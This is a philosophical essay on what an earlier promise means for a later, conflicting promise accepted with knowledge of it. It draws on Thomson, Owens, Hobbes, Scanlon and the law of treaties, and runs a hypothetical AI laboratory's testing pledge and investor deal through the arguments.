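# Informed Second Promisees: What a Claim Is Worth When It Was Accepted in Knowledge of an Earlier Commitment

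## Two promises that cannot both be kept

Promises conflict when one party makes them to different people and cannot keep them all. For example, someone might agree to have lunch with one friend and help another move house at the same hour, or a manufacturer might sell the same week's output to two buyers. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the seventeenth century about what effect such promises have. Courts and legislatures have developed separate rules for owners who sell the same land twice, people who induce others to break their contracts, and lenders with competing claims to one borrower's assets.

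A promisor makes a promise to one party, the first promisee, and later makes a conflicting promise to another. If the second party accepts knowing of the conflict, it is an informed second promisee. That knowledge might cancel what the promisor owes the second promisee, put its claim behind the first promisee's, or reduce what it can recover. It might also make the second promisee answerable to the first. These possibilities now matter in practice to investors who put money into AI companies after reading the companies' public safety pledges, though whether such a pledge is a promise to anyone needs separate argument.

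In an invented case, an AI laboratory promises an association of hospitals that it will release no new model until outside testers have had it for six months, and the hospitals accept. The laboratory finishes a model on 1 June and gives it to the testers that day, so the promise rules out release before 1 December. An investor who has read the promise to the hospitals then pays $100 million for a stake in the laboratory and a promise that the model will be released by 1 September. The stake is worth $130 million if the laboratory meets that date and $110 million if it releases the model in December. Early release would cost the hospitals $40 million.

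The investor stands to lose $20 million if the laboratory misses the September date, and the hospitals stand to lose $40 million if it doesn't delay. The choice of date is fairly easy, since the hospitals were promised first and stand to lose more. It is harder to say what the laboratory owes the investor if it waits, and what the investor owes the hospitals if it doesn't.

### What a promise gives its recipient

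Everyone has a duty not to injure anyone, but a promisor owes a promissory duty only to the people who received the promise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains. Philosophers of rights say that these people hold a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* says that one party has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty *to that party* to do it. An employee's claim to wages, for example, is the employer's duty to the employee to pay them. The hospitals have a claim that the laboratory hold the model back. If the promise to the investor is valid, the investor has a claim that the laboratory release the model by 1 September. The testers and the hospitals' patients may care a great deal about the date without having a claim under either promise.

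The laboratory owes performance to the hospitals, so a breach wrongs them. Outsiders may disapprove, but only the hospitals have a complaint, and the laboratory would have reason to seek forgiveness only from them. The philosopher David Owens, in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations* (2016), takes this standing to forgive as a sign of who was wronged.

The promisee also controls the duty while it lasts, and can release the promisor from it. Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that thoughtful people commonly accept this power, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said the promisee has a "temporary authority" over what the promisor does in the matter. Judith Jarvis Thomson points out in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) that a promisee may be willing to sell a release but not to give it away. But only the holder of a claim can sell it or give it up, so the investor cannot release the laboratory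 from its promise to the hospitals by paying the laboratory.

On Thomson's account, a promisor cannot create a claim alone. The promisor's offer gives the other party the power to acquire the claim by accepting. An informed second promisee has therefore accepted a promise it could have declined, and it makes sense to ask whether it should have declined.

### An obligation can lose and still be there

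Suppose the laboratory rightly waits until December. One might infer that the investor never had a claim to September, because the laboratory cannot have been required both to wait and not to wait.

Thomson accepts half of this. She imagines promising a banana to each of two people and then finding only one. Telling her that she ought to give it to both would be no help, and she thinks it would also be false. But she rejects the step from "I ought not to keep this promise" to "this person has no claim". She argues from the case of a manufacturer that contracts to supply company C with 100 widgets on Friday, then contracts to supply company D with 100 on the same day. Because a supplier lets the manufacturer down, only 100 widgets will be ready. C would lose $1,000 without them and D would lose $800. Thomson says that the manufacturer must warn both companies and try to buy a release from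 one of them, probably D, whose release should be cheaper. If there is no time to negotiate, the manufacturer may deliver to C but must absorb at least part of D's loss.

Thomson concludes that both companies held claims against the manufacturer all along. If a promise created a claim only when the promisor ought, all things considered, to keep it, the manufacturer would just have to work out which company had a claim. The other company would have no claim to waive, and no more right than a stranger to compensation for its loss. Thomson finds that unbelievable. She makes the same objection to the idea that every promise implicitly includes the condition "if I ought to".

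The laboratory is in a similar position. The investor would want at least $20 million to give up the September date, and the hospitals would want at least $40 million to give up their six months, so it would be cheaper for the laboratory to pay the investor. But if the investor has no claim because it knew of the earlier commitment, the laboratory doesn't have to pay it anything for a release.

Owens reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If you had to distribute a scarce lifesaving drug among equally deserving strangers, you would feel awful about those who died, but you would not think you had wronged them if you chose rightly. Suppose, however, that you had promised the drug to one group before discovering that it could save more people elsewhere. You might be justified in saving the larger number, but Owens argues that you would still have wronged the people you promised,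 and would have reason to ask for their forgiveness and not just their understanding.

This appeal to feeling is the weaker argument. Thomson herself would not call the feeling guilt where the promisor was entirely without fault, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reports the more basic objection that anyone who insists the feeling is guilt, and not merely deep regret, has already assumed that the agent did wrong. Release and compensation are better evidence, though not conclusive either. The same entry gives Simon Blackburn's example of a coach who rightly picks one player over another and should still encourage the one left out. The coach should do so out of ordinary decency, even though that player had no claim to a place. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* argues, partly from cases of blameless infringement, that infringing a claim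 does not in itself create a duty to compensate.

Shafer-Landau discusses a rival view on which rights are never outweighed, because they contain their exceptions from the start. On this view, the owner of a cabin, for instance, never had a right to keep others out in certain emergencies. Joel Feinberg objected that nobody has yet listed all the exceptions to even one right, so if the view were true, people would not know what rights they have. Thomson objected that such rights explain nothing.

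The built-in exception is more plausible for the cabin than for the widgets. A buyer whose supplier has sold the same goods twice would be surprised to learn that its contract had always contained an exception for that event. The blameless cases matter little here, because the laboratory knew of its first promise when it made the second and so is not blameless. It seems safe to say, then, that a promisor can be right not to perform and still owe the disappointed promisee something, in which case its obligation is outweighed. The widget case leaves open the effect of knowledge, since Thomson does not say whether D knew about C.

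### Four ways to lose part of a claim

People who agree that an investor who knew of the earlier commitment has a "weaker" claim may still mean different things, because the word could refer to at least four results.

The promise to the investor may never have bound the laboratory. Sidgwick reports the common view that a promise to do something immoral does not bind, because the duty not to do it came first and is paramount. Otherwise anyone could escape a duty by promising someone else not to fulfil it. Hobbes went further and held that an earlier covenant makes a conflicting later one void. This is the strictest version of the first-in-time rule, under which the earlier of two conflicting promises prevails. If the promise to the investor is void, the investor cannot complain of a breach in December and has no claim to the $20 million. It might still ask for its $100 million back, but only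 on the ground that it paid for a binding promise it never got.

The later promise may instead bind the laboratory but yield to the earlier one. In December this can look much like a void promise, since the model stays unreleased on 1 September either way. But if the hospitals decide in July that three months of testing is enough and excuse the laboratory from the rest, a promise that had yielded would now require release by 1 September, while a void one would leave the laboratory free to wait until December. If the hospitals insist on the full testing period, an investor holding a promise that yields can still complain of a breach and may recover the full $20 million.

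Riedener and Schwind defend an intermediate view in *The Point of Promises*. In their example, Ottoline promises her bicycle first to Bertrand and then to Ludwig, with equally good reason to give it to either. They hold that Bertrand should get the bicycle and that the second promise creates no duty to give it to Ludwig. But if Ottoline can serve the purpose of the second promise in some other way, they think she must do the next best thing, such as offering Ludwig her unicycle. A laboratory in her position would not owe the investor a September release, but it might owe the investor whatever else would serve the same purpose without cutting the testing short.

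A third possibility is that the promise binds but the remedy for breaking it is smaller. Contract law separates whether a promise binds from how much the promisor owes for breaking it. A comment in the American Law Institute's Restatement of contract law, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, allows relief for breach of a binding promise to be limited to restitution (giving back what the promisor received) or to an amount based on how far the promisee relied on the promise. The comment is not about informed second promisees, but the same remedies would be available for them. The choice of remedy matters a good deal with these figures. Full compensation for the delay is $20 million. Exchanging the stake for the original $100 million would leave the investor $10 million worse off than keeping a stake worth $110 million.

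Thomson gives one reason to reduce a remedy. If a student stakes his house and car on a professor's promise to be in the office at four o'clock, the student is responsible for the loss. An investor that paid for a date it knew the laboratory had already promised to someone else is somewhat like that student. But the laboratory should have foreseen the investor's $20 million loss, while no reasonable promisor would expect the student's.

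Finally, the investor may owe something to the hospitals. Their claim is against the laboratory, and the investor promised them nothing, so any duty it owes them must have a source other than a promise. Whether it has such a duty does not follow from the other results, since an investor could have a good claim against the laboratory and still be liable to the hospitals, or have a void promise and owe them nothing. This liability can cost the investor more than losing its claim would. If the laboratory releases on 1 September, the investor gains $20 million from the timing. If it then has to make good the hospitals' whole loss, it pays $40 million and ends up $20 million worse off than if it had let the date go.

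### Changing what the investor knew

To find out what knowledge does, the dates and sums should stay fixed while the investor's part in the story changes.

Suppose first that the investor had never heard of the promise to the hospitals. Early release would still cost the hospitals $40 million, and the laboratory would still be unable to keep both promises. The earlier promise does not depend on what the investor knows. This uninformed investor is the baseline. Its position seems to be the same as that of Thomson's company D, with an ordinary claim and an ordinary loss of $20 million. If an informed investor should recover less than the uninformed one, the difference is due to its knowledge.

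Suppose the investor did not know about the laboratory's earlier promise but could have found out, because the laboratory had published it and the investor's lawyers never looked. This investor did not knowingly accept a conflicting promise. But if only knowledge of an earlier promise reduces a claim, investors have a reason not to look for one. Some areas of law deal with this by treating a party as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

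In the last version, the investor read the promise and then proposed the September date itself, perhaps refusing to pay without it. An investor that accepts a date the laboratory offers takes advantage of the laboratory's willingness to break its word, but one that proposes the date may have caused that willingness. This change most directly affects whether the investor must answer to the hospitals. Its effect on what the laboratory owes the investor is less clear, because in every version the laboratory knew about the earlier promise and took the $100 million anyway.

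## The rule that the earlier promise wins

Many people's first thought about the laboratory will be that the promise to the hospitals came first. Hobbes's strict version of the first-in-time rule rests on a similar thought, that someone who transfers a right to one person today no longer has it to transfer to someone else tomorrow, so the later promise gives its recipient nothing. Owens notes that the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf said the same.

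### Giving the same thing away twice

Before it made any promises, the laboratory was free to release its model in September or hold it back. When it promised the hospitals six months of testing, it gave them the decision about any earlier release. Nobody can give away what they no longer have, so when the investor later offered $100 million, the laboratory could give it only a stake, not the decision about a September release.

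If this is right, the investor's knowledge makes no difference to its claim. An investor who had never heard of the hospitals would have received nothing either, because the laboratory would have had just as little to give. (Property law has important exceptions that protect buyers who did not know of an earlier right.)

The argument works only if a promise is a kind of transfer, as Grotius thought. He compared promising to parting with property: a promise to give something is a step towards parting with the thing, and a promise to do something parts with a piece of the promisor's liberty. Owens doubts that anything is literally transferred. He thinks the comparison rests on a more basic idea, that people can bind themselves to do something only because they were free to do it or not. That idea seems to lead to Hobbes's rule even without transfer, since a promisor who has already given its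 word is no longer free.

Grotius seems to have stopped short of this rule, however. He wrote that no promise can oblige anyone to do what is "in itself unlawful", and Owens suspects that the words "in itself" matter. Eating human flesh is wrong in itself, so a promise to do it cannot bind. Attending an ordinary lunch is wrong only for someone who has promised to be elsewhere, so Grotius can allow that even that person's promise to attend binds. Hobbes could not make this distinction, because he thought that all obligations come from covenants and that no act is wrong in itself. Releasing a model in September is like attending the ordinary lunch, at least if the only objection to it is the promise to the hospitals.

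Philosophers still disagree about whether the transfer view leads to Hobbes's rule. Thomas Pink argued in 2009 that it does, and that this counts against the view. Seana Shiffrin denied in 2011 that it does. According to Owens, she holds that a promise to do something immoral in itself is invalid, but that a promise that conflicts with another promise is sometimes valid.

Shiffrin's position makes sense if the freedom a promisor gives up is always freedom in relation to a particular person. When the laboratory promised the hospitals, it lost its freedom to release early without wronging them. It was still free to wait until December without wronging the investor, and it gave up that freedom when it took the investor's money. On this version the laboratory is more like a borrower who knowingly takes on more debt than it can repay than a seller who sells one thing twice. Owens uses the borrower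 example himself, and he thinks such a borrower should feel guilty towards whichever lender goes unpaid.

### When the later promise matters more

The previous section's example of the lunch and the house move is a problem for Hobbes. Suppose you promised the lunch first, and John, the friend who is moving, cannot move without you. Owens, following Thomson, thinks that the earlier date of the lunch promise counts for something but that you should help John. If that is right, Hobbes cannot hold both that people ought to do whatever they have an obligation to do, as he assumed, and that only the lunch promise binds.

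A follower of Hobbes might reply that you should help John because he needs help, whether or not you promised it. This is less convincing if John turned down another helper because he was relying on your promise, since your promise is then part of the reason he needs help.

The follower could instead disregard the order of the promises and say that only the one you ought to keep binds. Owens tests this against three marks of an obligation. First, it makes sense to do something simply because one is obliged to. Second, an obligation rules out some considerations, so a conscientious person who has promised to go on holiday with a friend doesn't weigh up the attractions of a later invitation. Third, someone who breaches an obligation generally has reason to feel guilty, and other people have reason to blame them. Owens finds that the abandoned lunch still has these marks. Going to it would be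 an intelligible mistake. Your own convenience should play no part in the choice between your friend and John. Guilt would be appropriate if you stayed away, although your friend should not blame you, because you had a good justification.

Owens also compares moral reasons for breaking a promise with physical obstacles to keeping it. If a flood had closed the road to the restaurant, you would have no reason to feel guilty about missing lunch. He argues that a pressing moral reason to be elsewhere doesn't relieve guilt in the same way, so it cannot have ended the obligation as the flood would have.

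Some of this evidence is weak. People can intelligibly act on obligations they only think they have, and the promise to John would by itself rule out acting for your own convenience, even if the lunch promise had lapsed. The argument therefore rests mostly on guilt, and Owens admits that someone with a good enough theory of promising could tell people their guilt is misplaced. He replies that none of the theories he examines gives a clear reason to say so. Thomson's widget manufacturer is better evidence against Hobbes, because it would owe the disappointed company nothing if their contract were void.

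### Escaping a duty by promising the opposite

If both promises can bind, however, the promisor may be able to escape the earlier one by making the later one. Sidgwick had this worry about promises to do wrong. But he thought that a promise can sometimes displace a duty. Someone who has promised all the money they can spare to an undeserving friend has a duty not to give it to a deserving hospital, even if they should have preferred the hospital before they promised. He admitted that it is hard to say how far promises can do this.

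Holly Smith (1997) shows in *A Paradox of Promising* how a promisor could exploit this rule. Dean Baker has money for one adjunct teacher. The Classics department needs the post less than other departments do, but if it gets the money it will run a fair search and hire Baker's cousin. Baker therefore promises the money to Classics and then keeps her word. Lin assigns values to the options in *Promising to Do Wrong*. Giving the money to Classics is worth 8 and giving it to History is worth 10, while keeping a promise adds 5 and breaking one subtracts 5. The promise therefore changes the better choice from History, by 10 to 8, to Classics, by 13 to 5, and Baker can say that she is only doing her duty.

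The same arithmetic would let the laboratory override its promise to the hospitals. If every promise has a weight of 5 and nothing else counts, the promise to the hospitals puts 5 on the side of waiting and the promise to the investor puts 5 on the side of release. If the laboratory then makes the September promise to another investor, release wins by 10 to 5. A promisor that wanted to break its word would only have to promise the opposite to enough people. Any acceptable view of conflicting promises has to rule this out, and the need to do so is the best argument for giving the earlier promise some kind of priority.

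Smith's own solution is to give keeping a promise no moral value but still count breaking one as bad. Baker then does best by making no promise and giving the money to History, which scores 10. If she promises it to Classics, she can score only 8 by keeping the promise or 5 by breaking it. Lin doubts that anyone can justify treating keeping and breaking so differently. He imagines a woman who tells her secretary that she will shop on Saturday, mixes up the days and shops on Sunday, with hardly any effect on the secretary. He argues that if keeping a promise doesn't make the world better, it is hard to see why breaking this one makes it worse.

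Conflicting promises raise a different problem. Under Smith's solution, Baker should not make the promise, but once she has made it, Classics still wins by 8 to 5. Likewise, a laboratory that has promised September to two investors breaks two promises by waiting and only one by releasing. Lin himself separates the question of whether a whole course of promising and performing is justified from the question of what to do after making a promise one should not have made, and the hospitals need an answer to the second question.

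The hospitals hold a claim, and the laboratory cannot cancel it by finding a good use for the $100 million that the later promise brought in from the investor. Smith describes a promise that also did some good. Dean Allen promises three new posts to the Chemistry department to persuade Marilyn Jones to come and run it, although English and History need the posts more. Jones turns out to be an excellent chair and wins large grants, and Smith thinks Allen was right to make the promise. But nobody had promised the posts to English or History, so they had no claim like the hospitals'.

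Under a modest version of the first-in-time rule, a later promise does not by itself weaken an earlier one, which would block the evasion. John's need could still count, because he needed to move house before anyone promised him anything. The investor's loss has a weaker claim to count. Suppose that missing the September date would cost the investor $60 million instead of $20 million, which is more than the hospitals' $40 million. The investor would suffer that loss only because it had paid for a date that the laboratory had already promised to someone else. If such losses counted in full, a promisor could escape an earlier promise by making the later one expensive to break. It seems reasonable to discount them, at least where the second promisee knew of the earlier promise, though ignoring them is harder to justify where it did not.

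None of this shows that the later promise is void. Sidgwick worries that the laboratory might gain permission to release in September, but it gains no such permission if it must keep its word to the hospitals and pay the investor $20 million for the disappointment. Voiding the promise to the investor would save the laboratory that $20 million and so make double promising cheaper, which is an odd result for a rule against evasion.

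One reply to this applies only to informed promisees. An investor who knows about the hospitals is helping the laboratory get out of its promise, and the prospect of compensation might encourage that help, whereas an investor who doesn't know is a victim of the manoeuvre. Thomson and Gary Watson make the validity of some promises depend on whether the promisee was at fault in accepting them, which requires an account of that fault.

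### Nicaragua's canal

Governments make conflicting promises too. In the Bryan-Chamorro Treaty of August 1914, Nicaragua granted the United States the exclusive and perpetual right to build a canal across its territory, by the San Juan River or any other route, and a site for a naval base on the Gulf of Fonseca. The United States agreed to pay $3 million. But Nicaragua had promised Costa Rica in 1858 that it would not make a canal contract without first hearing Costa Rica's opinion. In 1888 the American president Grover Cleveland, arbitrating between the two countries, found that Costa Rica's consent, not just its opinion, seemed to be necessary if a canal would injure its natural rights, which included its navigation of the lower San Juan.

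Costa Rica sued Nicaragua in the Central American Court of Justice, which the region's states had set up under a 1907 convention. It argued, essentially as Hobbes did, that nobody can validly sell what does not belong to them, and it asked the court to declare the treaty void.

The United States was about as well informed as a second promisee can be. One of its presidents had written the award of 1888. Costa Rica told the court that its legation in Washington had asked the State Department to prevent ratification. It also showed the court the resolution consenting to the treaty, in which the US Senate recorded the protests of Costa Rica, El Salvador and Honduras and declared that nothing in the treaty was intended to affect those countries' existing rights. In effect, the United States had agreed to take its grant from Nicaragua subject to those rights.

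The court ruled for Costa Rica on 30 September 1916, according to WorldCourts' *International Case Law Database*. It held that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's rights, but it declined to rule on whether the treaty was valid. The British jurist Humphrey Waldock later explained in a report for the United Nations that it declined because the United States was not a party to the case and the court had no jurisdiction over it. On 9 March 1917 the court also ruled for El Salvador, finding that the naval base would threaten El Salvador's security and violate its shared rights in the gulf. This time the judges told Nicaragua to use every lawful means to restore the legal position that existed before the treaty.

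Nicaragua refused to comply with either judgment. The U.S. State Department's *The Minister of Foreign Affairs to the Secretary of State* (1917) contains the note in which Nicaragua's foreign ministry defended the refusal to the other Central American governments. The ministry argued that Nicaragua had sold only an option, which the United States could use on a route that did not touch Costa Rica's rights. This was fair, since all the judges had agreed that Costa Rica had no veto over such a route. The ministry's other main argument was that Nicaragua could not restore the old position without breaking its treaty with the United States, which the court had no power to judge.

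This is very close to the evasion that Sidgwick thought absurd. The court had not invalidated the later promise, and the promisor then gave that promise as its reason for not repairing the breach of an earlier right. But the rulings are poor evidence that a later treaty is valid when the second party knew of the conflict. The court did not decide that question, because it could not take a right away from a country outside its jurisdiction.

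### How treaty law gave up on voiding the later promise

Hersch Lauterpacht tried to write a version of Hobbes's rule into the law of treaties. He was special rapporteur, or lead drafter, for the International Law Commission, which prepares codes of international law for the United Nations. Article 16 of his 1953 draft made a treaty void if performing it would breach one party's obligation under an earlier treaty. The rule applied only if the breach would seriously harm the other parties to the earlier treaty or defeat an essential part of its purpose, and Lauterpacht exempted treaties of a general, legislative kind.

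Unlike Hobbes, Lauterpacht relied on what he took to be a general legal principle against "contracts to break a contract". He thought that states commit a legal wrong when they agree to violate someone else's treaty rights, and that the wrong taints their agreement. This reasoning concerns what the parties do by making the deal rather than what the promisor has left to give, so the second party's knowledge becomes relevant. Under the draft, which he revised for the United Nations in 1954, the later treaty was void whatever the second party knew, but a party that had been unaware of the earlier treaty might be entitled to damages for its loss. In the laboratory's case, an investor might recover its $20 million if it had been unaware of the earlier commitment, but would have no such right if it had known.

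The next rapporteur, Gerald Fitzmaurice, thought that a later treaty with new parties should generally remain valid even if it conflicted with an earlier one. A state that had signed both would have to choose which to perform and might owe reparation to the parties to the other. If it kept the earlier treaty, it would owe reparation to the other parties to the later one only if they had not known of the conflict. Fitzmaurice and Lauterpacht disagreed about whether the later treaty was void, but neither provided compensation for a party that had signed it knowing of the conflict.

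In his 1963 report, Waldock, Fitzmaurice's successor, abandoned the idea that a treaty is void if it conflicts with an earlier one. He doubted that the ban on contracts to break a contract was a general principle of law. Even if it was, he did not think it should govern treaties, which states use for purposes as different as transferring territory and founding organisations. Like Fitzmaurice, he noted that states often update postal, copyright or aviation conventions by making a new agreement among those willing to sign, and that a strict rule would give any state that held out a veto. The United Nations Charter offered a milder model, under which members' Charter obligations prevail over their other agreements without making those agreements void.

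Waldock's evidence from the courts was weaker. In the *Oscar Chinn* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice applied a 1919 convention on the Congo, even though some of the parties to an earlier treaty had made the convention without consulting the others. It ruled similarly in a dispute about the Danube. But the states in these disputes had all signed the later treaty, so neither case involved a first promisee who had been left out of it. Waldock conceded that such cases were not entirely conclusive.

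His best argument challenges the basis of the transfer view. He wrote that a state that promises not to make a conflicting treaty normally keeps the power to make one. It is only obliged not to use that power, and is responsible for the breach if it does. The exception he discussed was a state that transfers part of its treaty-making power to an international organisation, and so may no longer hold that part itself. Ordinary promises, including the laboratory's promise to the hospitals, do not transfer power in this way.

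Waldock still treated as void any treaty that violates a fundamental norm of international law, such as an agreement to take part in the slave trade or genocide. His distinction is close to the one Owens finds in Grotius, between acts that are wrong in themselves and acts that are wrong because of an earlier promise.

Lauterpacht had already moved partly in this direction. In the comment on his 1954 revision, he wrote that the usual problem was deciding which treaty should prevail, and that invalidity should be reserved for gross conflicts that raised a question of good faith. Knowingly signing a treaty to defeat another state's rights might well raise that question.

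When the Commission returned to the subject in May 1966, its draft article dealt with the obligations of states whose treaties are incompatible (United Nations, *857th meeting*, 1966). Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, takes the same approach. If a state has made incompatible treaties with two others, each treaty governs its relations with the other party to that treaty. Neither treaty is void because of the conflict, and the article does not give the earlier one priority. If the laboratory, the hospitals and the investor were states, the laboratory would owe the hospitals the delay and the investor the September release, and it would have to answer for whichever promise it broke.

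Article 30 does not distinguish between a second party that knew of the earlier treaty and one that did not. Waldock had not carried over the condition that the second party not know of the conflict, and the Commission's final draft, according to the United Nations text, left out responsibility for failing to perform a treaty. The convention expressly leaves open what a state owes for concluding or applying an incompatible treaty. A state that signed knowingly therefore has a valid treaty, but article 30 doesn't settle whether it can recover anything when the other side performs the earlier treaty instead.

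## What accepting a promise with knowledge does to the claim

An informed investor, unlike an uninformed one, accepted a promise that it knew conflicted with another. It might therefore have no claim, or a claim to less because it had less reason to count on September. The promise might contain an unspoken exception for the hospitals. The investor might have a good claim but a duty not to press it. Whatever its claim is worth, it might also share the blame if the laboratory breaks its promise to the hospitals.

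### Fault in accepting

In *Giving One's Word*, a chapter of *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) imagines two villains planning a coup. The first volunteers to assassinate the President. The second accepts and offers in return to assassinate the Vice-President and the Speaker of the House. The first villain then repents and does nothing, which leaves the second dangerously exposed. Thomson thinks the first owes the second no compensation, and she concludes that the promise never gave the second a claim.

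Another case leads Thomson to reject the simple explanation that nobody can have a claim to a wrongful act. You need a copy of G. E. Moore's *Ethics* by tomorrow morning, and she guarantees to get you one. The only copy she can find belongs to a man called Smith, who is away, so she would have to break into his house. She must not do that, but she doesn't think she can ignore the harm you suffer for lack of the book. You had a claim, even though she could satisfy it only by doing wrong.

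Thomson thinks a promise gives no claim if keeping it would be impermissible and the promisee was also at fault for accepting it. She calls such a claim "stillborn". She thinks the two cases differ because the villain was at fault for accepting the offer of a murder, whereas you did nothing wrong by accepting the offer of a book. According to Owens, Watson endorsed this view in 2009.

Thomson does not say exactly what puts a promisee at fault. Owens suggests that her two cases probably differ in what the promisee knows. Anyone who accepts an offer to kill knows that keeping the promise will wrong somebody, while someone who accepts the offer of a book may not know that it belongs to a third party. If knowledge is enough for fault, the investor is at fault too, because it knew that a September release would wrong the hospitals. It would then have no claim to the release or to the $20 million.

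Thomson supports her rule with cases of coercion and fraud. A gunman who forces someone to promise him $1,000 gets no claim to the money, and neither does a seller who passes off a painting by Marvin Witherspoon as a Van Gogh. In another case, a man needs 100 widgets at once because his barn has burned down, and he promises a neighbour the market price for them. The neighbour has a claim to the money if lightning started the fire, but not if the neighbour started it.

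These cases give little support for voiding the promise to the investor. In each of them, the promisee's fault limited the promisor's choices or information. But the laboratory knew at least as much about the hospitals as the investor did, and it could have refused the money. The comparison would be closer if the investor had first driven away the laboratory's other backers.

### The book that C had already promised

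Owens offers a counterexample to the idea that knowledge puts a promisee at fault. A needs to borrow a book from C far more than B does. When A asks for it, C hesitates, and soon afterwards agrees to lend it to B, who is more charming. Before C hands the book over, A goes back and gets C to promise it to A instead. A knows that C can keep this promise only by wronging B.

Owens thinks the promise to A is valid. Working out how to keep a promise is usually the promisor's business. A can also think that C should not have promised the book to B, so the resulting mess is entirely C's responsibility. Someone might reply that the promise is valid only because lending a book, unlike murder, is not wrong in itself. Owens asks what "wrong in itself" could mean beyond foreseeably wronging someone. Even sticking a knife into a person is not always wrong, since surgeons do it.

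Owens adds a case in which the promisee has doubts from the start. A friend volunteers to be your best man, although you both know he will be spending the year in Australia. You wonder aloud how he will manage the cost and his other commitments, but he insists and you accept. When he later tries to back out, perhaps you should let him. But Owens says the promise binds him until you release him, and he can't escape it by telling you that you should never have accepted.

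The book example is less damaging to Thomson than it looks, because A needs the book so much. Perhaps C ought to lend it to A, even if that wrongs B. In that case keeping the promise to A is permissible, and Thomson can agree that A has a claim, whatever A knew. To test her view, we need a case where A needs the book less. Suppose A wants it only to fill a gap on a shelf, while B needs it for an examination, and A knows this but gets the promise anyway. If C then rightly lends the book to B, A's complaint of having been wronged seems weak. Owens could still say that C created the conflict, but that no longer seems a good enough reason for C to owe A much.

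A case from Riedener and Schwind helps explain why need matters. Xiao has promised to meet Wilfred for coffee when she is invited to a once-in-a-lifetime tea with the Queen at the same hour. They hold that she may validly promise to go to the tea. Her promise to Wilfred ruled out some reasons for missing the coffee, such as the pleasure of a solitary glass of wine, but not every reason. A's great need for the book may be like the Queen's invitation, a reason the earlier promise did not rule out. A good price for a stake in a company is more like the glass of wine, since a promise to test models before release would be worth very little if the first attractive offer could displace it.

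It also matters that A asked for the promise. If C had offered A the book unprompted, and A had accepted knowing about B, A's claim against C would seem no worse than before. If A had pestered C for a week, C would still have promised freely unless the pestering amounted to a threat, and it would be odd for C to owe A less because A was persistent. But B would then have reason to be annoyed with A as well as with C. Pressure therefore mainly affects what A owes B, unlike need, which seems to affect what C owes A.

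The investor is closer to the A with the gap on the shelf, since it stands to lose $20 million and the hospitals $40 million. But it may have a defence that A lacks, because the laboratory could use part of the $100 million to pay the hospitals to shorten the testing. That would be an expensive way to meet the September date, but it would wrong nobody. An investor who leaves the laboratory to settle with the hospitals resembles the groom who leaves the travel arrangements to his best man. This defence isn't available to an investor who has heard that the laboratory means to release the model without asking the hospitals. So an investor is at fault if it accepts knowing that the laboratory will break its word, but not merely because it knows about an earlier promise that conflicts with the later one.

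Even then, voiding the promise would reduce the consequences of double promising for the laboratory, which was also at fault, and probably more so. By contrast, few people mind if one assassin breaks a promise to another.

Owens is not sure that even a criminal promise is void. He imagines a getaway driver whose accomplices see that he is losing his nerve and release him before the robbery. Owens argues that the driver should be relieved to have avoided a further wrong, and that staying away without the release could have been a further wrong only if the promise bound him. A feeling of relief is weak support for that conclusion, and Thomson's verdict that the repentant assassin owes nothing is easier to accept.

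Riedener and Schwind suggest a narrower ground for voiding a promise. In their example, Rachel and Ted know that their friend Josh will ask to borrow their car on Friday, and that they will owe him the favor because they have borrowed his for years. To avoid lending it, Ted promises Rachel that he will take the car to the mechanic on Wednesday. If the only point of the promise is to help Rachel avoid her duty, it does not bind Ted. Under this rule, the promise to the investor would be void if its purpose was to give the laboratory an excuse for cutting the testing short. It would not be void merely because the investor wanted an early launch for the money and knew of the earlier commitment. This rule is easier to defend than one based on knowledge alone, though it would void few promises to investors.

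### What an informed promisee can expect

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains promises by the assurance they give. His central rule, Principle F, appears in full in van Roojen's *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*. The rule applies when a promisor has intentionally led someone to expect a certain act, knowing that this person wanted assurance of it. The promisor must have aimed to give that assurance and must have good reason to think the attempt succeeded. Each side must also know what the other knows and intends. If these conditions are met, the promisor must do the act unless the other person consents to its not being done or there is some special justification for not doing it.

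On this account, what the investor knows can affect its claim directly. People normally expect a promisor to perform because they believe it takes its promises seriously. An informed investor can't reason this way, since a laboratory that takes its promises seriously will also be reluctant to break the one it made to the hospitals. Evidence of the laboratory's honesty supports a December release at least as well as a September one. The exception for special justification further weakens the investor's grounds for expecting a September release. If the hospitals' position justifies waiting, Principle F does not require release in September, and so gives an investor who understands this no reason to expect it.

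Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that Principle F is circular: the promisee expects performance because the principle requires it, but the principle requires it only if the promisee already expects it. Van Roojen thinks Scanlon can answer them, and takes the real issue to be whether the promisee's expectation can be justified without anyone making a mistake. Even if it can be in ordinary cases, it is much harder to justify when both parties know of an earlier, conflicting promise.

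Expectation comes in degrees, so the investor's claim might shrink instead of disappearing. Suppose the investor thought there was a one-in-four chance of a September release. If its stake would be worth $130 million with a September release and $110 million with a December one, its expected value was $115 million. A December release then leaves the investor $5 million short of what it could reasonably expect, rather than $20 million. Scanlon's principle does not specify this amount, but an account that protects reasonable expectations might well lead to it.

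Suppose the investor has studied the laboratory's record and found that it always breaks promises to outsiders when enough money is at stake. The investor then has excellent grounds for expecting the model in September. On this reasoning, it would have a stronger claim than an investor who thought the laboratory had scruples, which can't be right.

Doubt does not always weaken a claim, either. In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman considers a promisor so notoriously untrustworthy that the promisee rightly doubts him, and thinks the promisor may still have an obligation. If claims weakened whenever promisees had doubts, promisors could reduce their obligations by becoming unreliable.

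On Thomson's account, doubt need not matter. She describes promising as a "liability-shouldering device", which is why her widget manufacturer has to bear some of the loss when it can't supply both companies. A promisee may therefore want a promise because it doubts that the promisor will perform. An investor who thought September unlikely might have insisted on the promise so that the laboratory would bear the cost of a delay. For that investor, the promise is worth $20 million in December if the laboratory has to pay. What the investor could reasonably expect then depends on what the laboratory would owe it, so the expectation can't be used to work out the debt.

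This has limits, as Thomson's example of the student with his house and car at stake shows, but the investor's loss falls within them because it was foreseeable. Knowing about the hospitals gives the investor less reason to count on September. That knowledge reduces the investor's claim only if the investor was paying for confidence in the date rather than protection against missing it.

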